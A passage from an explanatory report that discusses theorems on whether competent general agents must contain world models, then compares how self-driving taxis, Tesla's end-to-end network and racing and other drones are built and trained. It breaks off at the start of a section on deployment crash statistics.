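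With $P = 0.8$ and $k = 3$, the chance of at most three successes is 0.26 and the chance of more than three is 0.74, so a competent drone flashes red. With $k = 4$, the chance of at most four is 0.67 and the chance of five out of five is 0.33, so it flashes green. The wrong flash would cut the drone's success to about a third of the best possible in the first case and half in the second, while a failure rate of $\delta = 0.1$ requires at least 90 per cent. Someone who knew nothing about the dock could run through the values of $k$, see the flash change from red to green at four out of five, and estimate $P$ as 4/5.

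Getting exactly 0.8 is luck, because any true value between about 0.67 and 0.88 could produce the same switch. With fifty attempts, the switch comes at forty and the range narrows to roughly 0.78 to 0.81. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole table of probabilities.

Five attempts correspond to a depth of 11: one sub-goal for the flash, and two for each attempt (get to the hover and try, then have the right outcome). The theorem's bound is then

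$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{10 \times 0.9}} \approx 0.19,$$

and at fifty attempts, or depth 101, it is about 0.06. The guarantee is looser than the ranges above because the proof uses an all-purpose inequality (Chebyshev's) that has to cover every combination of $P$, $n$ and $\delta$.

Halving the guaranteed error takes about four times the depth. Greater depth can also make up for unreliability. A drone with $\delta = 0.9$, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, meets the same 0.06 bound if it maintains that rate up to depth 901.

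The theorem is weak for rare events. If a gust throws the drone off its landing once in a hundred attempts, the bound at depth 101 with $\delta = 0.1$ is 0.015, which is larger than the 0.01 probability of the gust. The drone could therefore behave as if gusts never happened. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited depth need only learn the more common transitions. Much of the danger in driving comes from rare events, so the theorem leaves out a great deal that matters for cars.

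They conclude that there is no "model-free" shortcut to a general agent, and that training one is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. This weakens Brooks's position only partly. The drone must choose its flash before it makes any attempt, when looking again can't help because the outcomes don't exist yet. An agent that can try something, watch and correct itself has much less need to predict. The theorem also doesn't require the explicit, engineer-written representations that Brooks objected to, since the numbers may be spread invisibly through a policy.

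### Immediate goals, and a test

Theorem 1 gives no bound for agents whose goals have a single step, because its formula divides by zero at $n = 1$. Theorem 2 covers the most short-sighted of these agents, which care only about the state right after their next action. Such an agent can be optimal without any world model, because it needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove this by considering worlds in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is optimal there, whatever the probabilities are, so nobody could recover the probabilities from the agent's choices.

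The researchers also tested the extraction on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five different states. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount. The researchers then gave the agents either-or goals, at depth settings from 10 to 600, and estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

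| Steps of experience | Mean error at depth setting 10 | at 50 | at 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 4,000 | 0.088 | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper questions yielded little more information from the agents with 500 steps of experience, presumably because those agents contained little more information. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the estimates were surprisingly still good on average. That makes the result more relevant to real systems, which are rarely competent at everything.

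But these agents were model-based. The researchers built each one to learn a table of probabilities and plan with it, and the extraction procedure had no access to the table. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model known to exist, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model acquires one.

### Agents that randomise or cannot see

Theorem 1 covers agents that always act the same way in the same situation and can see everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

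Randomising hides some of what an agent has learned. If the drone tossed a coin to choose its flash, it would still succeed at least half as often as the best policy, and its choices would reveal nothing about the dock. The proof therefore needs $\delta$ below one half. Below that, the drone can still mix its choices when the two options are nearly equal, but it has to favour the better one when the gap is wide. Its policy still pins down the probabilities, though less tightly. For the docking drone with $P = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the two formulas give:

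| Landing attempts | Depth | Error bound, no randomising | Error bound, randomising allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 101 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The result for agents that can't see everything is stranger, because it holds even for an agent that sees nothing. Cifuentes explains that a blind drone moving at random will eventually be above the dock and try to land, and with no time limit this works as well as any other way of accumulating attempts. Only the opening choice between the two options requires knowledge. So the theorem holds because its goals require very little navigation skill, and Cifuentes suspects that it might fail if agents also had to be quick. It does fail if the goals are about what the agent observes rather than the true state of the world. In that case, if every state looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the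 probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it. Both points matter for a self-driving taxi, because its passengers care about time and its software works from camera images.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. In his version, the drone would be told either to flash green and then land successfully $r$ times in a row, or to flash red and then fail once. With $P = 0.8$, seven successes in a row have a probability of 0.21, eight in a row 0.17, and a single failure 0.20. A perfect drone would therefore flash green when $r$ is seven and red when $r$ is eight, which places $P$ between about 0.80 and 0.81. Richens and colleagues used much the same goals in their experiment, but with a weaker guarantee. Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ of Theorem 1.

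The two papers count goals differently, so their figures for how general an agent must be are easy to misread. Cifuentes describes his improvement as a drop from a doubly exponential number of goals to a singly exponential one, counting every goal in the family at which he assumes the agent is competent. Richens and colleagues also state their theorem for a whole family, but they point out that the proof uses only $n$ either-or goals, so by their count the number was never exponential. Cifuentes's real improvement is to make each goal smaller. Written out as sequences of successes and failures, a goal in Richens and colleagues' proof has 32 alternatives for five attempts and more than a thousand trillion for fifty, while a goal in Cifuentes's proof has two.

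### Patchy competence and single objectives

No real agent keeps a steady failure rate across all goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that this is unavoidable for any imperfect agent that chooses its actions by a fixed rule from the present state and the goal. For any failure rate below 100 per cent, there is some sufficiently deep goal at which such an agent does worse. This is plausible because shortfalls compound. An agent that does one step 95 per cent as well as possible does twenty such steps in a row 36 per cent as well as possible.

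They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. In one comparison, at a depth of 100, this cut the guaranteed error from 5.31 to 0.67 per cent. But to decide which transitions to certify, someone must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it, so the method suits an engineer with a trusted simulator better than an agent in an unfamiliar environment.

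Lu and colleagues illustrate this patchiness with an agent in a maze of 625 cells. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when they placed these at transitions it had passed, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions it had failed. Failure alone doesn't show whether an agent has a poor model or plans badly with a good one.

What about an agent with only one objective? Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out how much its policy reveals about its world. In an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, there are $A^S$ possible rules that assign one action to each state. They prove that for any reward that depends on the state, provided it isn't the same everywhere, each rule is the best one in an equal share of all possible environments. Learning which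 rule is best therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of $A^S$, and this amounts to exactly

$$S \log_2 A \text{ bits.}$$

In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the policy of a perfect single-objective agent carries about 46 bits, whatever the reward. A full description of that environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy carries about a fortieth of a bit for each. Anyone who could give a general agent deep enough goals in the same environment could estimate all 1,900 probabilities as closely as they liked.

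This is the closest the mathematics comes to comparing a specialised system with a general one, and the difference it shows is one of amount, though enormous. Harwood and colleagues assume a perfect agent without memory and an observer who initially knows nothing about the environment. The 46 bits also measure only what the observer can infer from the policy, so the machine may store more. For example, adding an encyclopaedia that a chess program never used would not change what an observer could infer from its policy.

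### New surroundings instead of new goals

All these results assume a fixed environment. Driverless cars mostly face the opposite situation, in which the task stays the same while the surroundings change. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a theorem about this case in 2024. As Richens and colleagues describe it, any agent that adapts to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, meaning a model of what influences what.

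Coping with changed surroundings takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals, because the agent must know what causes what. Suppose the drone's landing pad sways whenever the wind blows. To serve new goals in the same place, the drone only needs to know that wind and sway occur together. If someone bolts the pad down, the drone also needs to know that the wind moves the pad and not the reverse. A table of transition probabilities can fit either causal direction equally well, so an agent can handle new goals without knowing which is correct.

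The 2024 theorem applies even to an agent with only one goal. A machine that only drives would need a causal model if it could cope with a wide enough range of changes. Keeping a car inside its operating domain narrows that range but doesn't eliminate the changes, because roadworks and unusual lane closures occur there too.

The theorems so far assume that the agent is told which task or setting it faces. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) remove this assumption about the setting in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, so the agent has to work out its setting from experience. For example, a car might approach a bend that looks the same whether the road is dry or covered in clear ice. The right moment to brake differs, and the only clue is how the car slid at the previous corner. They prove that if two settings require different actions in a situation that looks the same, any agent that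 does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that situation with different memory contents in each. They also prove that if the memory is good enough to predict how each action would do on a family of one-step test goals, someone could decode from it an approximate model of each action's immediate effects.

The test used a small T-shaped maze. In half the trials, the controls for "up" and "down" were swapped with no visible sign. A network without memory reached the correct end in 19 per cent of trials, well below the 50 per cent it could have got by always choosing the same arm, because contradictory training at the junction kept it from settling on a choice there. A network that saw its last three steps reached 88 per cent, two with longer-running memory reached 75 and 78 per cent, and one whose input showed whether the controls were swapped reached 100. The researchers also tried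 to tell from each network's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit to the junction, they did no better than chance, because there had not yet been any evidence of the swap. On later visits, they were right at least 97 per cent of the time for the networks with memory, but still at chance for the one without.

These networks did learn something about their world by acting in it, but there were only two possible worlds, and 5,000 training episodes had covered both. The theorem also applies to agents that aren't general. For example, the icy bend is a problem even for a car with one destination.

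### What follows for taxis and general agents

The bound in Theorem 1 tightens smoothly as agents become more reliable and pursue deeper goals, with no depth at which a specialised system becomes a general one. This favours a difference of degree. Theorem 1 also implies that a competent agent has a world model, however it became competent. Since nobody has to add the world model as a separate part, it is a poor candidate for a component that would make the difference one of kind.

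However, the smoothness of the bound is weaker evidence than it seems. The bound relates a model's accuracy to a level of competence, but it doesn't indicate whether more of the same training would raise that competence, which is the test for a difference in kind. Lu and colleagues remark that failure rates often drop suddenly, so a smooth formula can describe a system that improves in jumps.

Theorem 1 doesn't apply to a driverless taxi, because the taxi accepts addresses rather than the kind of order the theorem requires, such as "brake on this wet bend ten times and skid at most three times". The taxi could still have a world model, and Waymo's system does contain one. Theorem 2 doesn't imply that the taxi can do without one either, because driving isn't short-sighted in the theorem's sense. A car that has to leave the motorway in a mile must start changing lanes now to reach a state many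 steps ahead.

The theorem shows that general agents of a certain kind must contain world models, but not every system with a world model is a general agent. A flight simulator, for example, predicts very well what a drone will do but pursues no goals. Richens and colleagues observe that an accurate model could in principle yield good behaviour for any well-defined objective, and suggest that this may be how systems trained on many simple tasks acquire abilities that nobody trained them for. This would also require a planner that can search the model and some way to give the system a new objective, and a self-driving taxi might lack either.

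The theorems don't establish any of the three abilities in the strongest claims for general agents, which are to invent a model, state it and act on it. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The drone that flashes red at three and green at four may have no way to report that it lands four times in five. An outsider worked that out by asking it a series of odd questions. The same limits largely apply to self-models. The 0.8 success rate reflects both the drone's own flying and the dock, but the mathematics doesn't require the drone to tell the two apart.

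The proofs are even further from covering invention. Every theorem here that recovers transition probabilities assumes a fixed list of states and actions, and most also assume that the agent is given its goal. The player in the unexplained ARC game gets no list of states and has to decide which differences between one screen and the next should count as different states.

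## How self-driving cars and drones are built

Engineers wrote the list of states for early driverless cars by hand. The software described a street as a set of pedestrians, vehicles, lanes and traffic lights, and the rest of the program worked from that description. Neural networks now do most of the driving, but published designs still show in fair detail which parts people write, which parts the networks learn, and which parts stay fixed once the machine is moving.

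### The modular car

Engineers used to split driving into separate programs that ran one after another, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A perception program turned sensor readings into a list of objects, and a prediction program estimated where each object would go. A planning program then chose a path, and a control program turned the path into steering and braking. Each program had a clear job, so engineers could usually tell which one had failed. But information was lost each time one program passed its results to the next. For example, the perception program might rate a cyclist only slightly more likely than a pedestrian wheeling a bicycle, but pass on only "cyclist, 12 metres ahead". The planning program then could not take the other possibility into account.

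The planner typically chose by adding up costs. In simplified form, it gave each candidate path $\tau$ a total

$$J(\tau) = w_1\,\text{risk}(\tau) + w_2\,\text{rule-breaking}(\tau) + w_3\,\text{discomfort}(\tau) + w_4\,\text{delay}(\tau)$$

and took the path with the lowest. Engineers set the weights $w$ by hand, and this turned out to be very hard to do well. Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, gives the example of a large puddle on a two-way road. The sensible course is to swing into the oncoming lane, because the driver can see that nothing is coming. Suppose the engineers charge 10 points for entering the oncoming lane and 4 for driving through a puddle. The car then ploughs through every puddle, however deep. If they swap the numbers, it swerves into the oncoming lane on blind bends too. They can add a term for visibility and another for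 the puddle's depth, but every exception needs a new term, and every new term upsets the balance among the old ones.

That planner could fairly be called "hard-coded", but the perception program beside it was often a trained network. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, the industry once used separate models to detect pedestrians, track cars and tell when a light turned green. Waymo found this "modular spaghetti" impossible to maintain at scale and moved to a few large networks.

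### What Waymo's car computes

Waymo's taxis make their real-time driving decisions on board. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes two computing units that normally share the work and can each take over if the other fails. Neural networks do most of the computing, while conventional code handles tasks such as scheduling the networks, moving data and keeping logs.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a series of networks, starting with a *sensor fusion encoder* that merges readings over time from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). The encoder produces a readable description of objects, their attributes and the road layout, along with *embeddings*, long strings of numbers that the system learned in training because they helped it drive. No engineer assigned their meanings. The readable description descends from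 the old hand-written list, and people still choose its categories. The embeddings can carry information that the categories leave out, such as, perhaps, the wobble of a tired cyclist. They also allow training to correct the whole chain based on a mistake in the final path, which the separate programs of the modular car did not allow.

A second network, a vision-language model, handles rare scenes. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and then tuned it on driving data. It uses camera images to supply hints about what a scene means, for example when a police officer directs traffic by hand at a crash. Waymo has found such models too slow for real-time control and too poor at judging space to drive on their own, so the fast encoder supports the moment-to-moment driving and the vision-language model supplements it.

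Both feed a third network, the *World Decoder*, which predicts what other road users will do, draws a detailed map of the surroundings and proposes trajectories, which are paths with a speed at each point. A separate validation layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that violates them or risks a collision. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, so it is more than a list of written rules, but it applies standards that people set in advance.

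The car also carries a detailed stored map, which Waymo calls a "prior", meaning a starting assumption that the system combines with fresh evidence. The map helps when heavy rain hides the lane markings. Because the car doesn't have to work out what is already on the map, it has more computing power for anything new, such as a temporary stop sign.

### A burning vehicle ahead

Waymo gives a vehicle on fire as an example of a rare scene. Suppose a taxi turns into a street where a van is burning at the kerb. The encoder identifies a stationary van, its distance and an open lane beside it. From the geometry alone, the decoder could propose a path straight past the van. The vision-language model adds a signal that the van is on fire, so the decoder should choose to turn round or take another street. The validation layer checks the new trajectory, and the car follows it. Waymo mentions only the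 clear lane, the signal and the change of route. The other steps are inferred from its description of what each part does.

Without the signal, the validation layer might not have helped, because driving past a burning van at a legal speed in an open lane doesn't necessarily break any traffic law or exceed any physical limit. In that case, the car can respond safely only if the slow model detects the fire early enough and the decoder gives its signal enough weight. Waymo has published no figures on either.

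Waymo's fleet has presumably met very few burning vehicles, so the knowledge that fires should be avoided probably came from the text and pictures used to train Gemini. No engineer had to write a rule about fires. But the taxi can use this general knowledge only to change its route, whereas a passer-by who saw the burning van might ring the fire brigade or look for someone inside. Drexler's distinction between broad knowledge and a bounded task describes this design well.

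### How the car learns

The networks in the taxi are distilled from larger ones. Waymo first trains "teacher" models, which are too large to run in a vehicle, and then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do. It trains teachers and students for three roles: a Driver, a Simulator that supplies artificial traffic, and a Critic that evaluates the Driver's performance.

Some of the training happens entirely in simulation, where the Driver receives rewards and penalties for its actions and adjusts its behavior. The simulated traffic has to react to what the Driver does. Engineers call this *closed-loop* simulation. In an *open-loop* simulation, which replays a recording, a car that cut across three lanes will do so again whatever the Driver does, so the Driver can't learn how other traffic responds to its actions.

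The rest of the training starts from real journeys. The Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records, the system generates better alternatives as training material, and the Simulator tests the retrained Driver. Waymo releases the new version only after its safety review finds no unreasonable risk. By this account, the Driver learns between releases, away from the road. A taxi that handles a strange lane closure badly in the morning would not learn a better approach by the afternoon, although the whole fleet may get one some weeks later.

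The old planner scored driving with a formula that people wrote. With the Critic, a trained network does part of the scoring, such as rating how smooth a turn was or how comfortable a stop was. Waymo tuned that network to assess particular qualities, including safety, obedience to traffic law and comfort. People therefore still decide what good driving is, but they express some of that decision through examples instead of weights in a formula.

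Waymo built the Waymo World Model to simulate events too rare to record. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Genie 3 learned from a wide variety of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can change the car's own driving, to test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it actually gave way. They can rearrange the road, the signals and the other traffic. They can also type a request, and such requests have produced scenes with a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what the taxi's sensors would have registered.

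Waymo also calls the system behind the Driver a world model, but the one built on Genie 3 is a simulator for training and testing, and doesn't drive the taxi. Someone still has to think of a scenario, such as meeting an elephant, before the car can practise it, although the generator will fill in details that nobody requested. In Chollet's terms, the simulator turns many unknown unknowns into known ones, but doesn't give the car a way to deal with those that remain.

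### One network from cameras to steering

An *end-to-end* design trains a single system to drive from sensor readings, without a hand-written planner. Decades ago, a network called ALVINN turned images of a road directly into steering commands. Guan and colleagues describe two problems with plain imitation of human drivers. First, the same view of a junction calls for different actions depending on where the car is going, so the network also needs the route. Second, when the car drifts slightly off a human driver's path, it meets situations that are rare in the network's training data, where the network makes larger errors and the car drifts further.

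Tesla now uses this approach on a large scale. Elluswamy's *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a talk at a computer vision conference, describes one large network that takes in video from all the cameras along with maps, navigation, sound and the car's own motion. As a rough illustration, he says that seven cameras and thirty seconds of history come to about two billion tokens (small units of data), which the network has to reduce to two: the next steering command and the next acceleration. With so much input, a network can easily learn to rely on the wrong cue, such as shaking branches that happened to accompany braking. Tesla addresses this mainly with data from its customers' cars, filtered for unusual events.

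The network can act without first producing a list of objects. Engineers can still prompt it for one, or for traffic lights, road edges or a plain-language explanation, and they use these outputs to find faults. In one of Elluswamy's examples, the network generates a description of a road blocked by cones and the conclusion that the car must change its route. This is closer to stating a model than anything in the older cars. However, a network can produce a sensible explanation and a sensible action without the explanation causing the action, and Elluswamy does not show in the talk how Tesla would detect this.

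His most interesting case is a car that skids on a motorway ahead of a Tesla. Elluswamy says the Tesla was already braking at about 4 metres per second squared before the other car hit the barrier and bounced back into its path. He takes this as evidence that the network anticipated the rebound. It may have, but it may equally have learned that a car sideways on the road is a reason to brake, without predicting anything about barriers. One video is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The procedure of Richens and colleagues could not settle the matter either, because the car accepts only destinations.

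The British company Wayve has used end-to-end learning since 2017, according to its announcement on the site of Zenzic, a British organisation for self-driving technology. In the announcement, Wayve promised robotaxi trials with Uber from 2026 and, from 2027, consumer cars that drive under their owners' supervision. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that Wayve wants one large model that adapts quickly to each customer's vehicles, because a separate network for each application would overload the company.

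Waymo and Tesla present their designs as opposites, but the designs differ less than their argument suggests. Waymo warns that the failures of a pure end-to-end network are hard to understand. Elluswamy answers that boundaries between modules are convenient for developers but limit how well the whole system can perform. Guan and colleagues call a system end-to-end if training adjusts all its parts to improve the final driving, whether or not it has readable intermediate steps. Waymo's main networks seem to meet this definition, and Tesla's network can produce many of the same readable outputs. The remaining differences are that Waymo has a separate layer that can veto a trajectory, uses lidar and radar, and relies more on detailed maps.

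At Tesla, too, the operating domain has little to do with the network. Elluswamy says that its taxis drive with nobody inside in Austin, Houston and Dallas, and that 1.3 million customers' cars have its self-driving software. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* says those customers' cars can drive almost anywhere under their "active supervision". Tesla's *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* adds that the features currently enabled do not make the car autonomous. Elluswamy treats all this as one body of software. It can physically drive on a mountain road in China, but the company and its regulators decide where it may drive without supervision.

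Outsiders cannot check these companies' accounts of their designs. The firms publish descriptions and selected videos but keep the networks, the code and most of the data private. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo announced its World Model without benchmark results or independent evaluations. Guan and colleagues left proprietary systems out of their survey when there was too little technical detail to compare them. The broad outline is probably reliable, since several firms describe similar parts and academic research uses them too. But nobody outside Waymo can tell how much of its validation layer is written rules and how much is trained network, and whether "hard-coded" is an accurate description depends on that split.

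### Predicting the road and choosing well

Academic driving research is more open about how a machine can use predictions. Many recent designs contain a *latent world model*, which predicts in a compressed code instead of in pictures. An encoder squeezes what the sensors have recorded so far, $o_1, \dots, o_t$, into a short list of numbers $z_t$, and a second network predicts the next list from the present one and a possible action:

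$$z_t = f(o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid z_t, a_t).$$

The system can feed each prediction back in to predict several seconds ahead. To plan, it does this for several possible sequences of actions, scores the predicted results, carries out the first step of the best sequence and starts again. This takes far less computing than generating every pixel of every possible future.

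Researchers also train driving systems inside such models. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) describes a system called Think2Drive, whose planner trains on many simulated drives at once within the compressed code. Another system, DriveLaW, passes the internal code of a network that generates driving video directly to the planner, so that the planned path fits the future the network predicts.

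Zeng and Dong conclude from the literature that a model that generates more realistic video or predicts recorded drives more accurately does not necessarily make a car safer once the car's own actions change what happens next. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, go further and reserve the term "world model" for models that predict how the future changes with the robot's actions, which excludes those that merely produce plausible video.

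A video generator might be trained on recordings in which careful drivers pulled out only when the gap was large enough, so in nearly every recording the oncoming cars had no need to brake hard. Its video of a junction might look flawless. But when prompted to show a car pulling out into a small gap, the generator may show the other drivers smoothly making room. A planner trained on this video would learn to pull out into small gaps.

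The usual tests can miss the problem. A common one measures how far a planned path lies from the path a human driver took in a recording. A path 30 centimetres to one side scores well even if it clips a kerb, while a safe path in the next lane scores badly. These surveys summarise many studies and do not offer one decisive experiment, but Elluswamy reports the same difficulty from inside a company that had good reason to trust its recordings. Networks that looked excellent on recorded data there did not always drive well.

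Tesla's simulator is a world model in the stricter sense, at least by design. It takes in a past state and an action and produces the next state, whereas the driving network takes in the state of the road and produces an action. Tesla can train both on the same recordings. Even recordings of clumsy driving are useful for the simulator, because they show what happens as a result. Engineers run the two networks in a loop and replay old failures, such as one in which the car passed too close to a pedestrian, to see whether newer software keeps its distance.

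### Drones that follow a route

The simplest autonomous drones, such as those that photograph crops, fly between points that a person has marked on a map. The flight software compares the drone's position, usually from satellite navigation, with the next point and calculates how the drone should tilt to fly there. A faster program adjusts the motors many times a second to hold that tilt. If cameras or other sensors detect a tree in the way, a planner guides the drone around it and back to the route. Other rules cover emergencies, such as turning for home when the battery falls below a set level.

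A trained network may estimate the distance to the tree. The rest of the drone's software is largely hand-written and carries out a hand-written list, so "hard-coded" describes this drone better than it describes any of the cars.

### Drones that race

Racing drones have to fly through a series of gates in the right order as fast as possible, and the best of them fly by trained networks. The first to match champion pilots was Swift, in Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues' *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). One part of Swift estimates the drone's position by combining its motion sensors with the gates that its camera detects and a map of the track. The other part, a small network, turns that estimate into thrust and rotation. The network practised in simulation for a reward that, in simplified form, was

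$$r_t = (d_{t-1} - d_t) + \lambda\, v_t,$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the centre of the next gate and $v_t$ measures how well the camera keeps that gate in view. If the drone gets 20 centimetres closer in one step, it earns 0.2. The researchers chose both terms and the weight $\lambda$. The network found the flying style for itself, including tighter turns than the human pilots made.

| Races | Autonomous drone | Human pilot | Drone's wins | Pilot's wins |
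|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published 2023 | Swift | Alex Vanover | 5 | 4 |
| Published 2023 | Swift | Thomas Bitmatta | 4 | 3 |
| Published 2023 | Swift | Marvin Schaepper | 6 | 3 |
| April 2025 | MonoRace | Three champions, one heat each | 3 | 0 |
| January 2026 | TII Racing | Minchan Kim | 4 | 5 |

Swift lost ten races, four because it hit the opponent, four because it hit a gate, and only two because it was slower. It had no information about its opponent and flew at full speed whether it was ahead or behind, while the human pilots could slow down to protect a lead. The researchers also hadn't trained it to recover from a crash.

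The next milestone came at a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, where the organisers chose the track and banned any outside help with positioning. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning drone, which had one camera and a motion sensor. A network picks out the gates in each image, and conventional geometry calculates the drone's position from the corners of the gates and their known locations on a map. A second network, with only three layers of 64 artificial neurons each, then sends commands directly to the four motors 500 times a second. The drone reached about 100 kilometres an hour. The organisers' table gives no finishing time for either side in the final, but the drone finished the two earlier rounds in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and the fastest human time in any round was 19.14 seconds.

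A rival team at the same event kept the older design, with separate modules for perception, position estimates, planning and control. According to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), its drone reached 43.2 kilometres an hour in the main time trial, and the team finished on the podium in several categories. The difference in speed fits the view that learned control is better when drones fly near their physical limits, but the teams also differed in many other ways.

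MonoRace is unusually clear about which parts of the design people supplied. Bahnam and colleagues publish the weights of the reward, including a crash penalty of 10 in every version and a weight of between 0.01 and 0.1 for keeping gates in view. They also wrote the equations for how the drone flies. In training, they randomly varied the numbers in those equations, in most versions by 40 per cent or more, so that the network would cope with a real drone that never quite matched the simulated one. They used the equations in flight too. Hard turns overloaded the motion sensor and caused crashes, so the team programmed the software to switch to the acceleration that the equations predicted whenever the sensor's reading strayed too far from it. The network that won the time trial had finished two of four flights with the sensor alone, and it finished all three flights with the correction.

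Engineers gave the racing drone, one of the most specialized machines in this report, an exact model of its own body. But it works only in the narrow conditions it was built for. Its vision software depends on rectangular gates, whereas a human pilot can adapt to a new shape without practice. It also could not detect other drones. In a race between four autonomous drones, it took off first, caught up with a slower one and flew into it.

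In January 2026 a human pilot, Minchan Kim, beat TII Racing's autonomous drone in a best-of-nine final. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that Kim often let the drone lead in the early heats, flew clean lines and waited for it to crash. With the score at four heats each, the drone clipped a gate in the ninth and could not recover. A researcher on the losing team, whose institute published the account, said that unfamiliar lighting could upset the camera and the air from a nearby drone could upset the sensors. The drone was fast, and tbreak's *Man vs Machine* credits the same team with the fastest lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds. The change of format may also have mattered, because a fast but fragile drone can win three single heats in a row but has more chances to fail in a best-of-nine final.

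The same event suggests that a drone can gain a missing ability within a year. MonoRace's team, which had crashed into another drone in 2025, won the top multi-drone race, and DroneDJ (2026) credits the win to its collision avoidance. But Dajani describes a four-drone race that day in which two drones clipped gates almost at once and a third spiralled off course. If the team did add collision avoidance, the improvement came from engineers, because the drone could not have learned to avoid others by flying more laps alone on the 2025 track.

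### Drones that hold a target

Armed forces and their suppliers publish little about how strike drones work. In outline, a person selects a target on a video image, and software tracks it and steers the drone towards it, so that the drone can complete its flight if the radio link fails. Trained neural networks can help the software track the target as the light and viewing angle change. The software's objective is the single target that the person chose, and it cannot reassess that choice.

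Some weapons instead search an area for anything that matches a description of a type of target. The person chooses a category, and how the software defines that category determines what the weapon attacks. Neither version needs general intelligence, and being narrower does not make a machine safer when its only task is to destroy something. Bahnam and colleagues note that very fast autonomous flight has obvious offensive and defensive military uses, though they hope it will be used mainly for civilian purposes.

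### Where each machine stands

The table places the machines on the five respects set out at the start.

| Machine | Who sets the objective | Goals and settings | Source of its concepts | What it represents of itself | Can it state its model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's taxi | Waymo, and the rider picks an address | Any address in its operating domain | Human categories, driving data and Gemini's training | Its position, motion and some faults | It lists objects and predicted paths |
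| Tesla's car | Tesla, largely through the driving it selects as examples | Any address, mostly with a supervising driver | Mainly patterns in customers' driving | Its own motion | It can describe a scene and give reasons in words |
| Route-following drone | Its maker and its operator | Any route within range | Mainly programmers | Its position and battery level | It reports its route and position |
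| Racing drone | The team, through a reward formula | The gates of a mapped track | Programmers and simulated practice | Its position, motion and equations of flight | Engineers can read the equations they wrote, but the network states nothing |
| Strike drone | The person who picks the target | One target or one type of target | Programmers, labelled images or the chosen picture | Its position and motion | It shows what it is tracking |

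The objectives of the leading self-driving cars and racing drones are largely hard-coded, but their policies are not. Nobody wrote down how hard to brake for a car that has begun to skid, or how fast each motor should spin halfway through a dive between two gates. The racing teams wrote their objectives as formulas, and the car companies convey theirs through rewards, a Critic and selected examples, but in neither case does the machine choose what counts as success. People also set the operating domain, and they can widen or shrink it without changing the network.

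The outputs are the most rigid part. Tesla's network can use what it learns about chickens, puddles and skidding cars only to control steering and acceleration, and more driving will never add a third kind of action. By the test set out earlier, this is a difference in kind between the car and a general agent, though it may take little work to remove. Elluswamy says that the technology carries over to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and that the network that generates driving video needed only some extra data to generate scenes of the robot walking through a factory and turning on command. But he showed only generated video of the robot, which can look right without being much use for control.

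## What the record of deployed cars and drones shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. At the human crash rate Waymo uses for comparison, people driving the same distance would have had about 1,020 crashes that injured someone. The taxis had about 180, or 82 per cent fewer. They also had 95 per cent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

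### How the comparison works

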